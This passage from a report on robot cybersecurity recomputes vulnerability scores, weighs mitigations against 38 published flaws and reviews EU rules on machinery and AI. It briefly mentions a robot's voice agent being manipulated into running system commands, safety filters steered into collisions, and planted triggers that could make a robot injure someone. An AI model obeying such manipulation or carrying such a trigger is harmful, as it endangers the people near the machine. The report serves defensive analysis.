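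"Reach" is 0.85 for a network attack, 0.62 for an adjacent one (such as one over Bluetooth), 0.55 for a local one and 0.2 for a physical one. The other factors are highest when the attack is simple (0.77) and needs no login or user action (0.85 each).

The second part rates the loss of confidentiality (*C*), integrity (*I*) and availability (*A*). Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss or 0.56 for a high one:

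*L* = 1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)

impact = 6.42 × *L*

The score is the sum of exploitability and impact, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. If there is no impact, the score is 0.

A different formula applies if the "scope" changes, meaning that a flaw in one component also harms something under separate security control:

impact = 7.52 × (*L* − 0.029) − 3.25 × (*L* − 0.02)¹⁵

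score = 1.08 × (impact + exploitability)

For a flaw that is as easy to exploit as possible and causes a high loss of all three properties, *L* is 1 − 0.44³, or about 0.915. The impact is then 5.87 with an unchanged scope and 6.05 with a changed one.

| Reach | Exploitability | Score, scope unchanged | Score, scope changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 3.89 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Adjacent, such as Bluetooth | 2.84 | 8.8 | 9.6 |
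| Local | 2.52 | 8.4 | 9.3 |
| Physical | 0.91 | 6.8 | 7.6 |

For the first Go2 flaw, the arithmetic gives the same score as the CVE record. The attack was adjacent and required someone to press a button, so the interaction factor falls from 0.85 to 0.62 and exploitability falls to 2.07. Adding the impact score of 5.87 gives 7.94, which rounds up to 8.0.

### A Bluetooth flaw with an internet score

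Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave the exoskeleton's missing Bluetooth authentication a score of 9.8, but under CVSS 3.1 an attack from Bluetooth range can score at most 9.6. A score of 9.8 fits an attack over the internet, so someone most likely entered "network" as the attack vector, though the paper doesn't list the values behind its scores.

The correct score is probably 8.8. The scope would change only if the flaw let an attacker harm something under separate security control, and nothing in the study suggests that the exoskeleton's motor controllers make their own security decisions. In CVSS, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high" and scores from 9.0 are "critical", so the flaw would drop from critical to high.

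The same mistake seems to affect other findings. The exoskeleton accepts every command once a device connects over Bluetooth, a flaw scored at 9.9, and three of the window cleaner's Bluetooth flaws score 9.1, 9.1 and 9.8. None of these scores is possible for an attack rated as adjacent. With an adjacent rating and unchanged scope, these four flaws and the earlier one would be high rather than critical, leaving at most 11 of the study's 16 critical ratings. The base formula cannot produce two of the exoskeleton's other scores, 9.5 and 9.7.

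The flaws can still cause harm despite these errors, and a stranger controlling someone's exoskeleton is dangerous whether the score is 8.8 or 9.8. But scores help companies decide what to repair first. Someone might have noticed the errors if the 38 findings had gone through an outside numbering authority.

### Adding safety to the score

CVSS 3.1 doesn't account for whether a flaw could lead to someone getting hurt. The Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS), proposed in a 2018 paper, adds a safety rating to the impact part of the formula, based on what the particular robot could do to people or its surroundings.

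RVSS also separates a robot's internal network from its external ones, and distinguishes between levels of physical access. CVSS gives physical attacks a low weight on the assumption that computers are in locked rooms, which is a poor assumption for a robot in a hospital corridor. RVSS also factors in how long ago someone first reported the flaw. That seems less helpful in a base score, because the rating could change while the flaw stayed the same.

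A simplified calculation shows how a safety rating can raise a score. Suppose safety becomes a fourth factor in *L*, with the same value of 0.56 for a high loss. (RVSS has its own weights, so these aren't official RVSS scores.) For the exoskeleton, *L* rises to 1 − 0.44⁴, or 0.963, and the impact rises to 6.18. Adding the exploitability of 2.84 gives 9.01, which rounds up to 9.1.

| Flaw exploitable from Bluetooth range | CVSS 3.1 | With the added safety factor |
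|---|---|---|
| Full control of the exoskeleton | 8.8 (high) | 9.1 (critical) |
| Control of a robot's movements only, with no loss of data or availability | 6.5 (medium) | 8.1 (high) |

The exoskeleton's score barely changes because its impact was already near the maximum. Accounting for safety makes a much bigger difference to the score of the second flaw, which CVSS rates as medium even if the movement could break someone's arm.

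Mayoral Vilches and colleagues illustrate the weakness of CVSS with a flaw in a Wi-Fi device that plugs into a car. An attacker could use the flaw to cause a crash, yet it scores only 7.6, or 8.8 if the scope changes. Both scores assume a low loss of integrity, which is odd for a flaw that lets an attacker send commands to the car. A high loss would raise them to 8.3 and 9.6. The example therefore exaggerates the weakness of CVSS, although none of these scores directly measures the danger to the driver.

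CVSS 4.0 has since added an optional safety rating that doesn't change the score. Organisations that use a product can also adjust a flaw's score for possible injuries in their own setting. In the Go2 record on GCVE, VulnCheck left the safety field undefined and gave the flaw 8.5 under version 4.0.

Leaving the field blank is understandable, because the same robot may be in an empty laboratory or a nursery, and the person who assigns the flaw its number can't know which. But the manufacturer could at least state the worst injury the robot can cause, and each operator could then adjust the score to reflect who is near the robot.

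RVSS doesn't seem to have spread far beyond its creators. RVD uses it alongside CVSS, but the Go2 record has only CVSS scores. Mayoral-Vilches led the work on RVSS, yet in 2026 he and his colleagues used CVSS 3.1 for all 36 findings they scored, including those that could injure the person wearing the exoskeleton.

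## What the classes imply for design, operation and law

Manufacturers already know how to prevent most of the flaws that researchers keep finding in robots. The exceptions are mainly flaws in AI models. For the preventable flaws, the important questions are how much each remedy costs, which weaknesses it leaves unfixed, and who has to apply it.

### A measure for each class

| Vulnerability class | Measure | Main cost | What it leaves open |
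|---|---|---|---|
| Shared keys | A unique key for each robot | An extra factory step and a secure record of the keys | A stolen key still works for its own robot |
| Missing or bypassed authentication | Set-up that requires a button press or a printed code | Support for owners who lose the code | Anyone who can touch the robot, and malicious software on the owner's phone |
| Missing authorisation | Ownership checks in the cloud | Server work, and staff to handle resales | Stolen accounts and attacks that bypass the cloud |
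| Forged firmware | Signed updates with secure boot | A suitable chip, and a signing key to guard for the robot's lifetime | Flaws in genuine firmware |
| Unsafe communication | Protected middleware | Certificates and some processor time | Stolen credentials, false sensor data and SROS2's own flaws |
| Configuration faults | Closed debug services | Slower repairs and diagnosis | Every service the robot still needs |
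| Any class that can cause dangerous movement | An independent safety controller | Extra hardware, wiring and testing | Spying, data theft and harmful movements within the limits |

The cost of a fix depends heavily on when the manufacturer makes it. A manufacturer can add an ownership check to its servers at any time and protect every robot at once, as Unitree did in July 2026. Secure boot and a separate safety controller need the right hardware, so engineers have to plan for them before production starts. The factory can start using unique keys with the next batch, but robots already sold need an update that replaces the shared key without locking out their owners.

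Closing debug services is probably the cheapest measure. Engineers lose a convenient way to diagnose faults, but a manufacturer could give repair staff a service that starts only after someone presses a button inside the case and logs in.

Unsafe input handling has no row in the table because no single measure removes it. Developers can use data formats that can't contain instructions, check the length of every input, and run each program with only the permissions it needs. Restricting permissions also limits the damage from errors nobody has found yet.

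Surve and colleagues argue that defences need to work together across a robot's layers. They want the middleware to authenticate each session, the robot to check its sensor data before it plans a movement, and the motor control to enforce hard limits and recover automatically. They scored three humanoids (Pepper, the Unitree G1 EDU and Agility Robotics' Digit) using a table that matches 39 attacks to 35 defences, and the scores ranged from 39.9% to 79.5%. Such a score is more useful for finding missing defences than for ranking robots, because a robot with many good defences might still share one key with its whole fleet.

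### How many of the 38 flaws would these measures have prevented?

The estimate below roughly tests the measures against Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' March 2026 study of a lawnmower, an exoskeleton and a window cleaner. A measure counts as preventing a finding if it would stop an outsider from using the flaw as the study describes. Each finding counts once, under the measure that deals with it most directly.

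Three measures need wider definitions to be useful here. "A unique key for each robot" should mean a ban on all shared, default and embedded credentials. "Protected middleware" should mean protecting messages on every link, and "closed debug services" should also cover closing any other service that outsiders don't need.

| Measure | Findings prevented | Rated critical | What they were |
|---|---|---|---|
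| No shared, default or embedded credentials | 6 | 5 | Two logins for the lawnmower's broker, three sets of company credentials exposed through the exoskeleton's app, and the window cleaner's cloud credentials |
| Authenticated set-up | 7 | 4 | Bluetooth access to the exoskeleton and the window cleaner, including their commands and stored data |
| Ownership checks in the cloud | 4 | 3 | Three ways to get another exoskeleton owner's data or pairing secret, and a leak between two companies' products |
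| Signed updates with secure boot | 3 | 2 | Unsigned firmware on two robots, and one unencrypted download |
| Protected messages on every link | 4 | 0 | The lawnmower's unencrypted traffic (listed twice), and forged and replayed commands to the window cleaner |
| Closed debug and other unneeded services | 4 | 2 | Debug access on all three robots, and the lawnmower company's open database |
| Independent safety controller | 0 | 0 | None |
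| None of these | 10 | 0 | See below |
| Total | 38 | 16 | |

The measures would have prevented 28 of the 38 findings (74%), including all 16 rated critical in the study. Excluding the duplicate and the doubtful entries, they would have prevented 24 of 30 (80%).

With the original, narrower definitions, the total falls to about 18. A unique key for each robot would have replaced the lawnmowers' shared broker login, but it would not have protected the company passwords exposed through the exoskeleton's app. One of those passwords gave access to a support mailbox with an estimated 3,300 emails, some containing recovery codes for the company's payment and shop accounts. Protecting the middleware alone would have prevented none of the 38. The lawnmower runs ROS 2, but the study lists no flaw in how its internal programs exchange messages.

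Authenticated set-up addresses more flaws than any other single measure. If pairing also encrypted the Bluetooth connection, it would keep strangers from exploiting four more flaws that the table lists under other measures: the exoskeleton's debug mode, the window cleaner's update service, and that robot's acceptance of forged and replayed commands. The total would then be 11. The underlying errors would remain, so an attacker who took over the owner's phone could still exploit them.

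The safety controller scores zero because it limits what an attack can do but doesn't prevent the attack. Roughly a dozen of the findings could have led to unwanted movement. A separate controller could have capped the exoskeleton's motor force, or kept the window cleaner's suction running regardless of the commands it received. For someone wearing the exoskeleton or standing under the window cleaner, that protection may matter more than several of the measures that score higher.

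Ten findings remain. Two concern outdated software, which needs regular maintenance, though a signed update could deliver the repair. Two concern privacy. The others are:

- a cellular connection that the owner can't turn off
- loose file permissions
- a possible number-conversion error
- a Bluetooth link that one stranger can occupy
- weak limits on cloud accounts
- an app whose code isn't disguised, which hardly needs fixing

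The 74% estimate assumes that the manufacturer implements each measure correctly, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. For example, the G1 EDU seems to have had its own key, but Unitree's cloud gave that key to any logged-in account. The estimate also relies on hindsight, because it matches measures to flaws that researchers have already described.

### Running a robot that nobody will fix

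An operator can't rewrite a robot's firmware or fix its manufacturer's cloud service, but can often block the route an attacker would use to reach a flaw. The right step depends on the route. Turning off Bluetooth, for example, doesn't protect against a badly configured cloud service.

The usual first step is to give the robot its own Wi-Fi network, with a separate password and no access to other computers. The network should allow connections only to the servers the robot needs. The separate password keeps the main network's password off the robot, which matters because the Hookii lawnmower, for example, stores its owner's Wi-Fi password in readable form. But the mower also has a cellular connection, which stays open unless the owner can safely remove the SIM card.

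Operators can limit radio access by turning off Bluetooth after set-up, if the robot allows it, or by using a cable. They can also keep the robot away from public areas, although a Bluetooth signal can pass through a wall. The simplest precaution is to switch the robot off completely when nobody is using it.

Monitoring can reveal an attack that the operator couldn't prevent. A company could record a normal week of network traffic, then look for new destinations, large uploads or activity at night. In one session, the Hookii lawnmower tried to upload files more than 20 times at intervals of about two seconds, a pattern that even basic monitoring would detect. Monitoring wouldn't show whether this was an attack or the manufacturer's normal practice, and it would miss anything sent over Bluetooth or the cellular link.

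A reasonable rule is to withdraw a robot from use if a stranger could use it to injure someone and the operator can't block the stranger's access. On the published evidence, the Hypershell exoskeleton meets this test, because a stranger in Bluetooth range can send it commands while someone is wearing it. The HOBOT window cleaner has a similar flaw, but its owner can keep using it on low windows with nobody underneath. The Vision 60 is a harder case. A strong, secret Wi-Fi password would keep most strangers out, but a security team that relies on the robot may not notice if one gets in.

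Before selling or scrapping a robot, the owner should erase its data, delete the cloud account and change any Wi-Fi password it stored. Deleting the account may not erase the data held in the cloud. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues deleted the account for a window-cleaning robot, the session ended, but they got no confirmation that the cloud service had erased the data.

### Should robots carry their own AI defenders?

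Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues propose putting defensive AI agents on robots. An agent would learn how its robot normally behaves and respond to anything unusual, such as a strange Bluetooth connection. It would also write and install repairs by itself, and share warnings with agents on other robots. Their argument is roughly this:

1. AI agents can now find and combine flaws in a robot within hours.
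2. Manufacturers take months to repair flaws, and some refuse to.
3. Defences that follow fixed rules can't adapt to attacks that move between Bluetooth, the cloud and firmware updates.
4. Robots therefore need defenders that are as fast and adaptable as the attackers.

The first two premises are well supported, but the third is weaker. A robot that rejects unsigned firmware will reject it from an AI agent as reliably as from a person, however the agent reached that point. Fixed rules fail mainly when the attacker has valid credentials or when no rule covers the attack.

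The study's examples of automatic repairs are encrypting the lawnmower's connection, replacing hard-coded credentials and closing the debug service. These are basic controls that Hookii could have applied before selling the mower. An agent on the mower couldn't complete the first two alone, because encryption and new credentials also require changes on the broker. The study doesn't test a defensive agent, so it provides no evidence of how many attacks one would stop or how often it would interrupt legitimate work.

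An agent that can change a robot's software is also an attractive target. An attacker who manipulated it would gain its permissions, as happened when researchers manipulated the G1's voice agent into running operating system commands. Even without an attack, a mistake in the agent's repair could make a humanoid fall.

There is still a case for agents once the basic controls are in place. They could notice unusual activity from a stolen login, which neither encryption nor a signature check would catch. They might also be the only help for robots whose manufacturer has closed down. A sensible first step would be an agent that can monitor the robot, issue warnings and disconnect it from the network, but can't change the motor software.

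Such an agent is probably safest in the manufacturer's laboratory, where a mistake would do little harm. The study also recommends AI-assisted testing before release, and this is its most convincing suggestion. An agent that helped find 38 flaws in about seven hours could have found many of them before any customer bought the robots.

The proposal comes from people with a commercial interest in it. Most of the study's authors work for Alias Robotics, and they say the company's product, the Robot Immune System, should evolve in this direction. VicOne, a subsidiary of the security company Trend Micro, is also in the wider market for robot defences. Head Topics' *ロボットの認識・動作に及ぶサイバーリスク、VicOneが実機を用いた攻撃デモで可視化…RoboNext2026* describes VicOne's plans to demonstrate attacks on real robots, alongside its security products for AI-controlled machines, at a trade fair in Osaka in December 2026. Companies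 that sell basic controls have commercial interests too, but some of those controls, such as closing a debug port, don't require buying anything.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Since few customers can check a robot's security before buying it, manufacturers have had little incentive to pay for these measures. European law is starting to require them. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network. It also covers cloud services that the manufacturer provides and the product needs in order to work, so it would cover both Hookii's broker and SharkNinja's certificate policies.

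The Act's security requirements closely match most of the vulnerability classes. Products must have secure default settings, protection from unauthorised access and a limited attack surface. They must keep data confidential and protect commands, programs and settings from manipulation. Manufacturers must be able to distribute updates securely, and may not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. As written, the Act also covers at least six of the ten findings that the seven measures miss, including the outdated software and the excessive data collection.

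It also requires manufacturers to repair vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people would normally use the product for less time, and to tell buyers when support will end. They need a contact address for vulnerability reports and a policy on coordinated disclosure. Hypershell's refusal to accept reports would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

These duties apply from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duty took effect on 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026). If a manufacturer learns that criminals are using a flaw to steer its lawnmowers, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning about it. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

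The reporting duty has two large gaps. It covers severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, so a researcher's test on their own robot normally wouldn't trigger it. Also, until December 2027, the Act requires a manufacturer to report an exploited flaw but not to repair it. Robots sold before then remain subject to the reporting duty, but the other requirements apply to them only after a substantial modification. Many of the robots now in homes will therefore never get the five years of support.

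Enforcement is another open question. The Act requires security appropriate to the risk, and the manufacturer makes the first assessment of that risk. Most robots aren't on the Act's lists of important or critical products, which are subject to stricter checks. The lists do include home products with security functions and connected toys that speak or film, so some small companion robots may qualify.

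A manufacturer may agree to less secure default settings with a business customer, but only for a tailor-made product. This exception could cause disputes over research robots. The Go2 EDU, for example, is a standard model, so Unitree probably couldn't use the exception to leave the robot's messaging open to a whole network.

### Machinery, radio equipment and industrial standards

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, deals with physical danger. Neither connecting another device to a machine nor losing a wireless connection may create a hazard, and control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause one. The machine must protect safety-critical software, identify it on request and record any intervention in it. An emergency stop must work in every operating mode.

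In practice, the regulation could require a separate safety controller, even though it doesn't explicitly mention one. If an attacker who controls the main computer can also disable the emergency stop, the manufacturer will struggle to show that the machine withstands a foreseeable attack. The regulation also prohibits machines from changing their own settings if this could create a hazard, which would limit what a self-repairing AI agent may do.

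It excludes most household appliances, machines specially designed for temporary research use in laboratories, and machines specially designed for the military or police. Robot vacuum cleaners are therefore probably exempt, and so is the Vision 60 if it counts as a military or police design. According to Heute's *Mähroboter*, an Austrian news article, robotic lawnmowers are covered, but those already in people's gardens are not affected.

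The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, although industry groups tried to delay part of it. CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) proposed delaying the cybersecurity provisions until December 2027 so that manufacturers wouldn't have to prove compliance twice. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the request covered the sections on corrupted software and control systems. Aligning the dates makes some sense because the two laws overlap, but a delay would have left dangerous machines on sale for almost 11 more months.

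No such delay appears in the later sources. The Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), a Northern Irish government document from August, confirms the January date. So does Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*, a Spanish trade article. (Some older notices give 14 January, the date in the original text before a correction, as a table from IBF Solutions shows.)

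Radio-equipment rules provide some protection until the Cyber Resilience Act fully applies. Since 1 August 2025, Delegated Regulation 2022/30 has required internet-connected radio equipment sold in the EU to protect networks, personal data and users' money. That includes nearly every consumer robot with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The rules include little on physical harm or repairing flaws after the sale.

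Factories also use two sets of international standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO 10218 covers the safety of industrial robots, and its 2025 edition added requirements for addressing cyberattacks that could affect safety. IEC 62443 covers the security of industrial control systems. It sets requirements for how suppliers develop products, what protections those products have, and how operators divide a plant into security zones.

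| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Classes it covers best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting in force, the rest from 11 December 2027 | Nearly all software classes, including flaws in the manufacturer's cloud | Most duties for robots already sold, products made only for defence, many weaknesses in AI models |
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Any class that can cause dangerous movement | Spying and data theft, most household appliances, some research and military machines |
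| Radio-equipment rules | In force | Weak access checks, credentials and communication | Physical harm, long-term repair |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Voluntary | Attacks on the safety functions of industrial robots | Home robots, privacy |
| IEC 62443 | Voluntary | Access, communication, updates and configuration in factories | Home robots, manipulated or poisoned AI models |

### AI models fall between the rules

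Weaknesses in AI models get the least specific treatment. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act mentions poisoned training data and adversarial attacks, but only for AI systems that the EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk. The Department for the Economy explains that a machine's AI is high-risk only if it affects safety and the machine belongs to a category that already needs outside assessment, with some exceptions for how that assessment happens. The British government expects relatively few machines to meet both conditions at present, so few robots are likely to qualify soon.

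In July 2026, a new law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines out of the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply from 2 August 2028.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* calls the wait a "two-year limbo" and gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why. The criticism of the delay is fair, but moving machines out of the AI Act didn't cause all of it. The same law delayed the high-risk rules for AI in other products to the same date, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The bigger risk is that the Commission will write weaker requirements for machines or miss its deadline.

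EUROGIP notes that machines must still meet the general safety requirements in the meantime. One of these requires that errors in a control system's logic not lead to hazardous situations. That seems to cover the safety filters that Bao and colleagues steered into collisions.

It is less clear which legal duties cover planted triggers and manipulated instructions. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires machines with "self-evolving behaviour" to stay within their defined task and movement space, but a language model that stops learning before the robot goes on sale may not count as self-evolving. If a planted trigger makes a kitchen robot attack a hand, its manufacturer has probably broken the general duty to prevent hazards, provided the regulation covers that robot. But neither law specifies how to test for a trigger, and no reliable test exists yet.

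### Country of origin is a separate question

Some governments want to restrict robots from particular countries, above all China. Whether to do so is a separate question from whether a robot is secure. Security measures protect an owner from outsiders, but the manufacturer holds the signing key, runs the cloud and can send new firmware to every unit. If a government can force the manufacturer to misuse that access, even perfect encryption and signed updates won't protect the owner.

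The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act keeps the two questions largely apart. Its technical requirements are the same for every manufacturer. Its introduction lists "non-technical" risks, such as who owns a company and whether its home country's laws allow arbitrary access to its data. Authorities should consider these risks too, and member states may set extra requirements because of them. Heute says that the Machinery Regulation likewise doesn't ban Chinese lawnmowers and treats Swedish, German and Chinese companies alike.

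A robot's country of origin is not a reliable guide to its security. Researchers have found serious flaws in robots from the Chinese companies Unitree and Hookii, the American companies SharkNinja and Ghost Robotics, and the Danish company MiR. Banning Chinese robots would remove some insecure products but leave others on sale, and it would also remove any Chinese robots that were well protected.

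A restriction can still make sense where the consequences of misuse are severe. A military base might reasonably refuse a robot with no known flaws if a rival state could compel its manufacturer to switch on the microphones. That decision should rest on evidence about laws, ownership and control, which a list of CVE numbers doesn't provide. The base should also test the robot it buys instead, because a trusted manufacturer can also leave a debug port open by mistake.
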